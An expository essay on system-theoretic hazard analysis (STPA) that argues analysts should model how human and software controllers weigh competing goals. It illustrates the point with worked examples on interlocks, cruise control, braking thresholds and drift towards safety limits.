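# Hazard analysis of controllers that adapt and trade off goals

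## Hazard analysis and the model of a controller

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers apply it to aircraft, chemical plants, cars and missile defences, ideally while they can still change the design cheaply. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, describes it as "investigating an accident before it occurs". The analysis produces scenarios of how a loss could happen, which designers then try to make impossible or at least less likely. Almost any system worth analysing includes a decision-maker, such as a pilot, a plant operator, a manager or a piece of software. The analyst therefore needs a model of that decision-maker, and with a poor model will miss possible accidents that a better one would reveal.

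In a handbook for practising analysts, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as the loss of anything that a system's stakeholders value and are not willing to give up, such as lives, an aircraft, a surveillance mission or a company's reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. Hazards are defined separately from losses because designers control only some of what contributes to a loss. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a release of toxic gas, but they cannot choose the wind or stop a town from growing towards the fence, so the release is the hazard and the deaths downwind are the loss. The definition of a hazard also excludes states that a system needs in order to do its job. An aircraft in flight might crash, but aviation requires flight, so the hazard is two aircraft being closer together than the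 minimum separation. A safety constraint restates a hazard as a requirement, in this case that aircraft must keep at least the minimum separation.

### The older methods and their idea of a cause

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take the components of a system one at a time, work out how each could fail, and trace the effects upwards. The method is based on the assumption that accidents start with a part that fails. NASA relied on FMEA for years. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986 because an early calculation had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success.

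Fault tree analysis works in the other direction, from one undesired event down to the combinations of faults that could produce it. It assumes that a loss results from discrete events, each of which either happens or does not. The usual method in the process industries is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's piping diagram and combines each parameter, such as flow, with guidewords such as "more than" or "opposite". In a HAZOP, a cause is a deviation from what the designers intended, so the team mostly does not question the intention itself.

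The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* explicitly includes human and software errors, alongside hardware failures, in its definition of a fault tree. But a box labelled "operator fails to open valve" records only an event, and the tree has no place for why leaving the valve shut seemed sensible to the operator. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) criticizes chain-of-failure models in general for leaving out beliefs, past experience and decision-making, and for having no loops. Leveson and Thomas accept that the simplification was close enough for the electromechanical systems of fifty years ago, but they object to using it for systems full of software.

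### The control loop

Leveson's alternative comes from control theory, and a household thermostat illustrates its parts. The thermostat is the controller, and its goal is a set temperature. Its process model is its representation of the room, mainly the current temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how that temperature changes. The control algorithm uses the goal and the process model to select an action. If the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat calls for heat. That call is the control action, and an actuator, here the switch on the heating element, carries it out. The room is the controlled process. A sensor measures the room's temperature and returns the reading as feedback, which updates the process model and starts the cycle again.

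Any controller has the same parts. A pilot's process model is called a mental model, and the pilot's control algorithm consists of procedures, training, experience and judgement. Unlike the thermostat's algorithm, the pilot's can change over time. The manager of an oil refinery is also a controller, with a model of how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and a set of orders to give about that maintenance. Leveson takes four conditions for controlling a process from control theory: the controller must have a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to observe it.

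On this basis Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents happen when a system fails to enforce its safety constraints. Sometimes a broken part is the reason, but STAMP's distinctive claim is that an accident can occur even when every component works as designed.

The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. The sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, and its developers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software interpreted the noise as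 a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The craft hit the surface at some 80 kilometres an hour, by Thomas's figure. In terms of the loop, the process model wrongly represented the craft as being on the ground, and the control algorithm issued the command that would have been correct there.

The claim that no component failed rests partly on a definition, since Leveson counts a component as failed only if it does not meet its specified requirements. The engineering plainly did fail. Even so, better legs, better sensors or a second copy of the same software would not have saved the lander.

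The pattern is not limited to spacecraft. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, published in April 2026, describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, an unforeseen reaction was filling a reactor system with gas. A protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as designed, but this trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, which also worked as designed.

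### Four steps, one interlock

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. It is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less so in process plants, where HAZOP remains common. Leveson's book describes two steps that follow some groundwork, and the later handbook divides the same work into four steps.

Her simplest example is an interlock on a high-power energy source behind a door that a person opens and closes by hand. An automatic power controller has to turn the power off when the door opens and on again when it closes. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody can be inside while the door is shut.

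The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. Leveson starts with the hazard, but the loss it could lead to is clearly death or injury. The hazard is a person's exposure to the live source. The safety constraint is that the source must be off whenever the door is not fully closed. "Whenever the door is open" would be a worse wording because the door's position may also be unknown to the controller.

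In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and which information comes back. The person can open or close the door. The power controller can send "power off" and "power on" commands to an actuator on the source. Sensors report the position of the door. The controller's process model needs only two variables, the door (fully closed, open or partly open, unknown) and the power (on, off, unknown). An arrow from a controller in the diagram means only that it can send a command, which may not be carried out.

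In the third step, the analyst goes through the commands and identifies when each would be an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, may give one that causes a hazard, may give a potentially safe one too early, too late or out of order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. The results for the interlock fit in a small table.

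| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | Door opens and the power stays on | Not hazardous | Controller waits too long after the door opens | Does not apply |
| Power on | Not hazardous | Door is open | Door has not yet fully closed | Does not apply |

The last column is empty because both commands are single signals with no duration. The column matters for commands that are carried out over time, such as an instruction to climb away from another aircraft, where a pilot who levels off too early may still collide with it.

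Each of the four unsafe entries turns into a constraint on the power controller:

1. The power must be off whenever the door is open.
2. The controller must send "power off" within a set number of milliseconds after the door opens.
3. It must never send "power on" while the door is open.
4. It must never send "power on" before the door has fully closed.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but this doesn't ensure that an analyst has thought of every context in which "power on" would be dangerous. For systems bigger than an interlock, finding those contexts is the harder problem.

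The table also depends on which losses the owners listed in the first step. If the controller never turns the power back on, Leveson treats this as a possible quality problem and leaves it out of the table, since nobody gets hurt. If the owners had listed lost production as a loss, as STPA allows, it would belong in the table.

The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which explain how a loss could occur. In some, the controller acts unsafely. Suppose a person opens the door and the door sensor fails to detect it. The controller's process model still lists the door as closed, so it doesn't send the "power off" command, and the person reaches towards a live source. This can happen even though the software has no bug and its specification includes the first constraint. In other scenarios, the controller acts correctly but its action has no effect. The sensor reports the open door and the controller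 sends "power off" on time, but the command never reaches the actuator. The person assumes that the power is off because opening the door has always turned it off before.

The best remedy would be to run the circuit through the door, so that opening the door breaks the circuit and no controller has to act. If that is impractical, Leveson suggests a light to show whether the power is on. Because bulbs burn out, a lit bulb should mean that the power is off and the equipment is safe. The light also needs its own analysis, including how people will treat it over the years. Someone might block it from view when rearranging the workplace, or operators might find a way around it if it slows their work too much.

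### Where the goals sit

Bypassing a safeguard to save time is a different kind of problem from a faulty sensor, because the operator may know exactly what state the door and the power are in. The operator has become less willing to give up speed for safety. The interlock's own controller cannot make this trade-off because it has only one goal.

STPA represents a controller's goals. For Leveson, a controller's goal in STAMP is the set of safety constraints it must enforce. Leveson and Thomas have analysts write these constraints down as responsibilities. For example, an aircraft's brake control unit must pulse the brakes in a skid, and the flight crew must decide when braking is needed. They also describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and recognise that a controller can have several goals. Air traffic control must keep aircraft apart and also get as many through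 as it can, and Leveson points out that one way to raise throughput is to let aircraft fly closer together.

A list of responsibilities records that both goals exist, but not how much of one a controller will accept losing for the sake of the other. The standard loop has no separate part for that weighing, and even the goal has no settled place in it. Leveson counts the thermostat's setting as part of its process model in one passage, while one of her diagrams puts set points beside the control algorithm. The weighing falls to the control algorithm, which Leveson and Thomas define as the controller's decision-making process. Their basic guidance gives three ways for the algorithm to go wrong: it may be flawed as specified, its implementation may be flawed, or it may become inadequate over time. A bad trade-off could fit under any of these, but nothing in the list prompts an analyst to look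 for one. The handbook does discuss trade-offs elsewhere, as choices that engineers make during design. Thomas comes closest to the controller's own choices when he states the goal condition as a requirement that the controller "must have and prioritize appropriate goals". His accompanying diagram of the loop has one box for the process model and one for decision-making, and any prioritising has to happen in the decision-making box.

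## Controllers that change their rules and goals

In Section 8.5 of *Engineering a Safer World*, on human controllers, unsafe control actions by people and software fit in the same table, since either can omit a command or give it at the wrong moment. The causes are harder to analyze for people. With software, Leveson writes, "at least the algorithm is known and can be evaluated". This isn't true of a human operator, even one with a written procedure. Automated systems have "basically static control algorithms", apart from periodic updates, while people use dynamic ones, which they change in response to feedback and changes in their goals. Leveson credits this contrast to John Thomas, who set it out in a 2010 MIT research report written with her. Her main example, a car's cruise control, comes from the same report.

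### Cruise control and the driver

The engineers who design a cruise control start from a model of the car (its weight, engine power and response time), of roads and traffic in general, and of how propulsion and brakes work. From that they choose an algorithm. A simple one sets the throttle in proportion to the difference between the speed the driver asked for and the speed of the car:

throttle = K × (desired speed − current speed)

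K is a constant that the engineers pick. Suppose it is 10 per cent of full throttle for each kilometre per hour below the driver's chosen speed of 100 km/h. At 97 km/h the throttle is 30 per cent open. If the car slows to 95 km/h on a hill, the throttle opens to 50 per cent. The controller uses the same formula on ice, with a trailer, or with a passenger who needs to get to hospital.

A driver who controls the car's speed with the pedal also has a model of the car, though probably a cruder one. The driver knows roughly how fast the car accelerates at each pedal position, and uses this to work out a way of driving that suits the road, icy or dry, and the goal, which might be to obey the speed limit or to arrive by a certain time. The driver may later change this way of driving because the car performs differently, the driver has gained experience, or the goal has changed. People also seek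 out the information they need. For example, someone who picks up a rental car may test the brakes and steering before driving it onto a motorway.

### The designer's model, the operator's model and the plant

Leveson draws on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to explain why operators depart from even good procedures. Her explanation starts with the people who wrote the procedures.

Designers form their model of a plant before the plant exists, and the model describes ideal or average behavior. For example, a designer may think of a valve as having one closing time, when real valves' closing times vary with their materials and manufacture. Builders then depart from the drawings, and the plant changes over the years. Procedures and training are based on the designer's model, so operators learn that model first and then correct it against the actual plant, while working under time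 and production pressures that the procedures may leave out. Procedures are updated periodically, but always with a lag.

An operator who departs from the procedure may understand the plant more accurately than the procedure reflects. Operators can discover that the plant has changed only by trying things, and Leveson writes that the boundaries of safe behaviour occasionally "must be crossed" for anyone to learn where they now lie. In a manual task where speed and smoothness matter, an operator who never makes an error cannot know how much faster it would be safe to go.

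Other people tend to judge these experiments by how they turn out. The departure counts as doing the job if the operator's model was more accurate than the designer's, but otherwise the operator often gets the blame, even when the mistake was reasonable given the information available. Operators can also be wrong despite being close to the plant. Breaking off a landing is usually the safe choice, but the pilot can't see the whole airport, and Leveson mentions near misses in which the climbing aircraft came too close to another one taking off from a crossing runway.

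The written procedure is the easiest thing for a hazard analyst to put in the box marked "control algorithm". But an analysis based on it covers the operator the designers imagined, and misses whatever the real operators have since learned or stopped bothering to do.

### Three things called adaptation

The cruise-control example is persuasive, but it groups quite different changes together. Ice is a road condition that a car could detect with a sensor. Learning how a rental car brakes changes what the driver believes about the car, and perhaps then how they brake. Being late changes neither the car nor what the driver knows about it.

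A controller's behavior can change in three ways. In a *state response*, the controller applies the same rule as before but takes a different action because the state has changed. In a *rule change*, it adopts a new rule but keeps the same goals and the same weight on each. In a *goal change*, it adopts a new goal or gives an existing one more or less weight. Both a driver and a car's software can change in all three ways.

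| | Driver | Car's software |
|---|---|---|
| State response | Presses the pedal harder on a hill | Opens the throttle further on a hill, by the same formula |
| Rule change | Brakes earlier after finding that a rental car's brakes are weak | Estimates the car's load from how it accelerates, and resets K to suit |
| Goal change | Late for a flight, accepts a smaller gap to the car in front | Low on fuel, puts more weight on economy and less on holding the set speed |

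Both people and machines can respond to a system's state by following a fixed rule. Organisations often train operators in standard emergency responses, such as sounding the evacuation alarm whenever an indicator reaches a certain level. An operator who follows that instruction adapts about as little as a thermostat does.

Leveson's contrast between people and automated controllers doesn't hold for controllers that change their own rules. A controller that resets K alters its control algorithm in response to feedback, which Leveson treats as something only people do. Software that keeps learning after release has even more freedom to do this.

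Goal changes are harder to define. Any program can be described as following one fixed rule, including the controller that resets K. The low-fuel software in the table, which is hypothetical but would be easy to write, could be described as having one larger rule that takes the fuel level as another input. A more useful test is to apply the rule that the analyst actually examined to the present state. If the rule gives the action that the controller takes, only the state has changed. If it doesn't, the analysis is out of date, whatever the change is called. By this test, the fuel schedule is a goal change only if the analyst didn't know about it.

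The clearest counterexample to Leveson's contrast would be a machine that revised its own goals without following a schedule someone had set. Her book gives no such example. She writes that automated controllers "by necessity" have a single set of requirements, based on the designer's model. A cruise control's goal normally changes because the driver has pressed a button.

### The argument in five lines

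With those terms separated, the case for modelling how a controller weighs its goals is short:

1. A controller chooses its actions by its goals, its process model and its control algorithm.
2. Some controllers change how they weigh their goals while the system is in use.
3. Designers cannot list in advance every context in which a controller will do this.
4. An analyst who holds the weighing fixed will look only for scenarios that could arise under that weighing.
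5. The analyst will therefore miss loss scenarios in which a different weighing leads to an unsafe control action.

The first line is STAMP's own account of control, and the second is hard to deny of people. The third needs some support. In Leveson's missile-defence example, the software treats a detected object as an active track until the radar loses it for a set period, its predicted time of impact passes, or the system confirms an intercept. Operators can switch off any of these three criteria, but the designers hadn't considered that someone might switch off all of them. Tracks would then never become inactive, and an accidental "weapons free" command would make the software immediately send "fire enable" to the launch station, even with no threat in the sky.

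Three switches have only eight settings, and the designers still missed one. The circumstances in which a person starts to care more about speed than about safety are harder to list, so there is reason to expect gaps in any list of contexts. Making one is still worthwhile, because an analyst using STPA did find the missing setting, and the fix was then obvious.

The conclusion also applies only to the fourth step of STPA, in which the analyst looks for the causes of unsafe control actions. In the third step, an analyst can identify a driver's failure to brake when the car in front is too close without any theory of what drivers want. But if the analyst then treats the driver's weighing of goals as fixed, the obvious candidate causes are that the driver misjudges the distance, has learned the wrong following distance, or has brakes that don't respond. This list omits the driver who sees the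 distance correctly and knows the rule, but closes in anyway because they are late for a flight. A display showing the distance would help a driver who misjudges it but wouldn't address this cause.

Designers might not need to know the reason if they could limit what the car will do. Leveson seems to favor this approach when she advises designing the rest of the system around "worst-case human behavior".

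### Frozen software

A manufacturer that has tested one version of a brake controller has good reason to ship that version and not change it. If it does, the second line of the argument is false for that controller, and Leveson's contrast still holds. This objection is correct for such controllers. They are also easier to analyze, because the way they weigh goals will not change after the analyst has examined it.

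But a controller's trade-off between goals can be fixed without anyone having written it down. In the cruise-control formula, a larger K holds the speed more closely but can make the ride jerkier. The engineers may have chosen the value of K because it felt right on a test drive. That value sets how much comfort is given up for accuracy, even if the requirements never mention comfort.

The protection system that trapped the gas at Shell's Moerdijk plant shows the same thing at a larger scale. Under its fixed rule, keeping liquid out of the flare in effect took priority over letting gas escape. This priority must have looked harmless because, Leveson reports, everyone believed that the ethylbenzene used to warm the reactors could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Engineers had also set up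 the process control system for normal running, not for a restart, and it had no automatic reset to reopen the line to the flare. Leveson calls this a design flaw and doesn't describe it as a trade-off, but it seems fair to call it a trade-off between two protective goals that nobody expected to conflict.

How a controller weighs its goals can be even harder to see when its policy is learned. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) includes a case study of an automatic emergency brake that uses deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which training adjusts a neural network's parameters to raise a score. Engineers may include penalties for collisions and needless braking in such a score. How the trained network balances the two on a particular street depends on all its parameters together, and freezing the parameters preserves that balance but doesn't show engineers what it is. The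 paper also surveys earlier uses of STPA on systems with learned parts and finds that none modelled anything smaller than a whole component.

Frozen software also has to work in a changing world. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial reference software from Ariane 4 but flew a different trajectory, which violated an assumption in the software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch. The original hazard analysis for pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to use the devices in children. Leveson notes that drivers change too, adjusting their own control algorithms to get the best out of an automated system as they learn how it behaves. A car and its human driver therefore form a changing system even when the software is frozen.

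A controller may weigh its goals in a fixed way that nobody has written down. An analyst has to identify that weighing once, then check it again when the software or its surroundings change. If the controller can change the weighing itself, the analyst also has to ask what would trigger a change.

### Whether STPA covers this already

STPA can already classify these problems. A bad weighing of goals counts as an inadequate control algorithm, and Leveson's diagram of causes lists incorrect "adaptation" among the flaws that a control algorithm can have. But a category is useful to an analyst only if it helps them think of scenarios.

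The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas has more detailed guidance on flawed process models than on flawed control algorithms. For process models, it gives four causes and a long list of beliefs to check, including beliefs about current and earlier modes, capabilities, predictions and other controllers. For control algorithms, it lists three broad causes and adds only that the specific reasons "may be dependent on the application being studied". In one of its examples, a brake controller acts too late because of processing delays. In another, a flight crew leaves a faulty brake controller switched on because the procedures didn't tell them to switch it off. Neither example involves a controller giving priority to a competing goal. The handbook mentions training, procedures and past experience, but not goals, as examples of things that may shape human decision-making.

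Analysts have recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), and they still use the same broad category. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which offers a guideline for using STPA on AI, lists "improper control algorithms" among the things to look for. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) correctly notes that the exact nature of a loss scenario depends on the particular loss, hazard and unsafe control action, but this leaves the analyst to think of the scenario.

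STPA's developers have long been aware of the problem, at least for human controllers. In 2011 Leveson wrote that engineers "need better tools for including humans in hazard analyses", and pointed to additions by Stringfellow (2010) in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, described the use of STPA up to then as "ad-hoc" and proposed a formal procedure. An extension by France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, is more relevant because it covers why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate to the person at the time.

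*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), an MIT thesis, treats goals most directly. It gives analysts sentence templates to fill in. In one, the controller's goal conflicts with the goal of the wider system. In another, the controller ignores correct information because incentives have drawn attention to a different measure. In one of the thesis's examples, hospital managers require clinicians to acknowledge every laboratory result within an hour so that they stop missing critical ones. To avoid a reprimand, the clinicians get into the habit of marking results as acknowledged before they have properly looked at them. This can happen without anyone having a false belief about the patient or the software, so an analyst who checked only the process models could easily miss it.

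Harrington wrote the templates because analysts without training in human factors may not think of such scenarios, which implies that the category alone is not enough guidance. That seems right, but the evidence is thin. Harrington tries the templates on only one case, the American system for overseeing over-the-counter diagnostic tests, and one case can't establish how much they would help other analysts.

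The templates are also written for human controllers. In the general model that Harrington takes from Thomas, a controller has a current state. For instance, a defibrillator gives a shock when someone presses "start" in emergency mode but not in tutorial mode. For human controllers, Harrington replaces the state with a current goal, because people respond differently depending on what they are trying to achieve. The templates therefore keep the old contrast between human and automated controllers, and the prompts about conflicting goals apply only to the human ones.

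An analyst can also apply Harrington's templates to a machine. One template describes a controller with an incentive to maximise something other than what is best for the system. Applying it to a learned emergency brake gives a scenario in which the software detects a pedestrian correctly but brakes too late, because training penalised needless braking too heavily. The handbook's closest heading is a flaw in the specified control algorithm, but nobody specified the delay, which resulted from training.

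## How a trade-off between goals makes an action unsafe

Hand-written software can brake too late because of how it weighs its goals, just as a learned emergency brake can. The hand-written software's arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper.

A *goal* is something a controller tries to reach or get more of, such as an early arrival. A *constraint* is a limit that has to hold regardless of progress towards the goals. A *priority* is a goal's rank, which determines which goal takes precedence in a conflict but not how much of one goal makes up for losing some of another. A *weight* is a number that sets that amount. These are hard to tell apart in real workplaces. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) notes that objectives may be production targets, criteria to optimise such as cost, or constraints such as safety, and that the criteria are often implicit in local practice.

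### Three ways to combine goals

Suppose a delivery driver can take a stretch of road at one of three speeds. The figures are invented.

| Speed | Minutes | Collisions per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 |
| Fast | 7 | 6 |

With a *weighted sum*, the driver multiplies the collision figure by a weight, w, adds the minutes, and picks the option with the lowest total. If w is 1, the totals are 11, 10 and 13, so the driver chooses medium. If w is 0.2, the driver chooses fast, with a total of 8.2, and if w is 3, the driver chooses slow, with a total of 13. A weighted sum sets no limit on acceptable risk, because a large enough saving in time will make up for any risk.

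With a *strict ranking* that puts safety first, the driver goes slowly however long the delay. Time matters only when two options are equally safe, which almost never happens. If crawling for an hour cut the figure from 1 to 0.9, the driver would have to crawl, and staying parked would be better still. A company that makes deliveries therefore cannot put safety first in this strict sense, although plenty of companies say "safety first".

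The remaining method is to *maximise one goal within limits on the others*. If the limit is 3 collisions per million trips, the driver chooses the fastest speed that meets it, which is medium, no matter how much time going fast would save. STPA's safety constraints have this form, and it is usually the most sensible of the three for preventing a loss. But it doesn't reward the driver for being safer than the limit requires, so the driver would choose a slightly quicker route with 2.9 collisions per million trips over a much safer one.

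### The braking threshold

A driverless car's sensors detect something ahead that could be an obstacle or a plastic bag. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, F the loss from a needless stop and H the loss from a collision. Assume that braking always prevents the collision and that stopping for a real obstacle causes no loss.

If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, since the stop is wasted only when there is no obstacle. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × H. Braking is therefore the cheaper choice when

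p × H > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + H)

With H = 1000 and F = 1, the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Passengers complain about sudden stops, so the engineers raise F to 10. The threshold rises to 10/1010, or about 1%.

For an object at p = 0.5%, the expected cost of carrying on is 5 with either value of F. The expected cost of braking is about 1 with the old value and about 10 with the new one. The car used to brake for this object and now it doesn't, although its sensors, process model and formula are unchanged. An analyst who had examined the software with F at 1 would have predicted braking, so this is a goal change and not a response to the road.

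Passengers have reason to complain, because at the old threshold the weakest signals that trigger the brakes are false alarms 999 times in 1,000, and passengers feel every one. Aiming for equal numbers of needless stops and missed obstacles would still be a mistake. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt warns against equalising two kinds of error without considering the size of the losses. He gives the example of catching an early train to a job interview, where being early is much less bad than being late.

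F and H affect the threshold only through their ratio, so cutting H to a tenth has the same effect as raising F tenfold. Engineers might cut H because they now expect collisions to do less damage. The threshold also depends on how effective they assume the brakes are. If braking prevents only half of collisions, its expected benefit halves and the original threshold roughly doubles to 0.2%.

In STPA's terms, the result is as follows.

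- **Unsafe control action:** The driving software does not command braking when a real obstacle is in the car's path and the car could still stop in time.
- **Loss scenario:** A person is in the car's path. The sensors return a weak signal, and the software correctly gives signals of this kind a 0.5% chance of being a real obstacle. After complaints about needless stops, engineers have raised F from 1 to 10, which has moved the threshold from 0.1% to 1%. The software does not brake, and the car hits the person.

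An analyst would find no false belief in the process model, since 199 out of 200 such signals really are nothing. Better sensors would still help, because they would push more signals towards 0% or 100% and leave fewer in the range where the weights determine what the car does. Engineers could also give the car a milder action, such as slowing gently, which would have a smaller F and therefore a lower threshold.

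The old setting had this problem too. With F at 1, the car drives on towards a real obstacle whose signal comes in at 0.05%. Any threshold above zero leaves some cases like this, and a car that braked at every signal, however weak, would hardly move. Finding the scenario doesn't eliminate it, but the people responsible for the car can decide which threshold they accept and make sure that nobody changes it without their knowledge.

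Worries about needless braking also shaped the software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### What a limit costs

One fix is to take F out of the decision and require the car to brake whenever p exceeds 0.1%, whatever the passengers think. This would block the loss scenario above, which is a good reason to use limits. But a designer still has to trade off needless stops against collisions once, when choosing a limit of 0.1% rather than 0.01%.

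How much a limit interferes with other goals also depends on the situation. Suppose aircraft approach a runway in single file at 140 knots (nautical miles per hour). If they must stay at least 4 nautical miles apart, 140/4 = 35 can land in an hour. At 3 miles, about 47 could. (Real spacing rules also depend on the sizes of the aircraft.) The fourth mile doesn't reduce landings at three in the morning, when ten aircraft arrive an hour, but it prevents about twelve landings an hour at a peak, when fifty arrive.

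In economics, the shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the constraint is loosened. If V(b) is the best result the controller can get on its main goal with the limit set at b, the shadow price is the slope of V at b. It is zero when the limit doesn't restrict the controller. A limit fixes the amount of safety and lets its shadow price vary, the reverse of a weighted sum.

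If the controller is software that cannot break the limit, a high shadow price means only delay, but if it is a person who can, the shadow price measures the temptation to do so. An analyst who records only the rule "keeps aircraft at least 4 miles apart" misses that the pressure to go below 4 miles is greatest when traffic is heaviest.

Sometimes a controller cannot keep within all its limits at once. Suppose a car must stop for any likely obstacle but must never brake so hard that the vehicle behind would run into it. With a lorry close behind and a child in front, no action satisfies both limits. If the designers haven't ranked them, the outcome may depend on something arbitrary, such as which check the program runs last. Engineers often replace one of the limits with a large penalty, but the controller then has to weigh that penalty against its other goals.

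In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson retells a case from a chemical plant in England. Programmers had been instructed to make a reactor's computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. In effect, the instruction ranked leaving the controls unchanged above keeping the reactor cool, probably because nobody had foreseen that the two could conflict.

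Organisations often give people several goals without ranking them. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, lists the targets of SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management: three times the capacity, ten times the safety, half the cost and 10% less environmental impact. The list doesn't help an air traffic controller choose among these goals if they can't all be advanced at once. *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, a piece of air traffic safety guidance, describes controllers who face goals that no compromise will satisfy. When a result falls outside the agreed standards, it recommends examining why a balance wasn't possible, and not just which goal wasn't met.

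### Drift towards the boundary

In the braking example, the trade-off changes on the day somebody edits a number. Trade-offs between people's goals can shift gradually, and Rasmussen's model describes how.

Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company fails economically if work crosses the first, and the workload is more than people will accept if it crosses the second. If work crosses the third, performance is no longer functionally acceptable, and an accident may follow. Managers push work away from economic failure and workers look for ways to save effort, and together these pressures move the work towards the third boundary. Along the way, people try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compares to the random jitter of gas molecules. Variations that save money or effort are more likely to last, so the overall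 movement isn't random.

Behaviour can drift towards a safety limit without anyone starting to care less about safety. A driver who wants to arrive quickly and stay within a limit will drift towards that limit just by finding quicker routes. Drift is therefore weak evidence that the weights on the goals have changed, though they may well change too.

People also can't see the boundary clearly. The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) explains that Rasmussen's diagram has a second line for the perceived boundary because nobody knows exactly where the real one is. Backup protections make the boundary even harder to see. If a plant has several layers of defence, someone can break one without any visible effect, and how safe that is depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge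 in 1987. Separate people, each trying to keep costs down, made the decisions about its loading, passenger numbers, timetable and transfer to a different port, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker describes a slower case. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a mechanism in its tail failed. A nut moved up and down a long screw to tilt the horizontal part of the tail, and without enough grease the thread wore away. When the manufacturer launched this line of aircraft in the mid-1960s, it recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, then rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on hours, which for Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for thread wear also grew,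 from 2,500 hours to about 9,550.

Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators supported the changes, and Dekker writes that the people involved broke no rules. He attributes the pattern to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure what it saves by greasing less often, but it can't easily measure how much safety it has given up, and each uneventful year seems to prove that the last extension was safe. In terms of the braking formula, the planners had good data on F and almost none on p.

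The official interval can't explain the whole accident, though. Investigators found no sign that mechanics had greased the recovered screw adequately at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Dekker argues that this was also normal work. Mechanics often did the job at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through access panels that barely had room for one hand.

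Hollnagel calls the everyday version of this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. He says people and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against what they spend doing it. They can't maximise both, and they need at least some of each. They rarely work out the balance, relying instead on rules of thumb such as "normally OK, no need to check" or "someone else will check it". One of his examples, from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, is a saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done this about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, before he lost a thumb.

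Such habits can save a lot of time. Hollnagel calculates that at an airport with 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 radio transmissions per arrival, cutting one second from each transmission saves 11 minutes of radio time an hour. He insists that the trade-off is never wrong in itself, and that people learn only in hindsight that they should have been thorough. The blog post *Caveat promptor* (2025), also from Surfing Complexity, applies this to software companies whose leaders respond to an outage by telling engineers to be more careful. Such a warning puts more weight on thoroughness without giving anyone more time for it.

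Hollnagel doubted that machines make this trade-off quite as people do. In a passage from his book on the subject, quoted by mamund (2014), he argues that a machine can make the trade-off only if its designers build it in, and that the machine then uses an algorithm, whereas people use rules of thumb. The braking formula fits this description well.

### Explaining accidents and predicting them

Almost every organisation is under pressure to save money and effort, so after almost any accident an investigator can find a series of small savings that led up to it. Drift is therefore easy to see afterwards, but this doesn't show that anyone could have used the drift model to predict the accident. To test the model properly, researchers would also have to count the organisations that made the same savings under the same pressure and had no accident.

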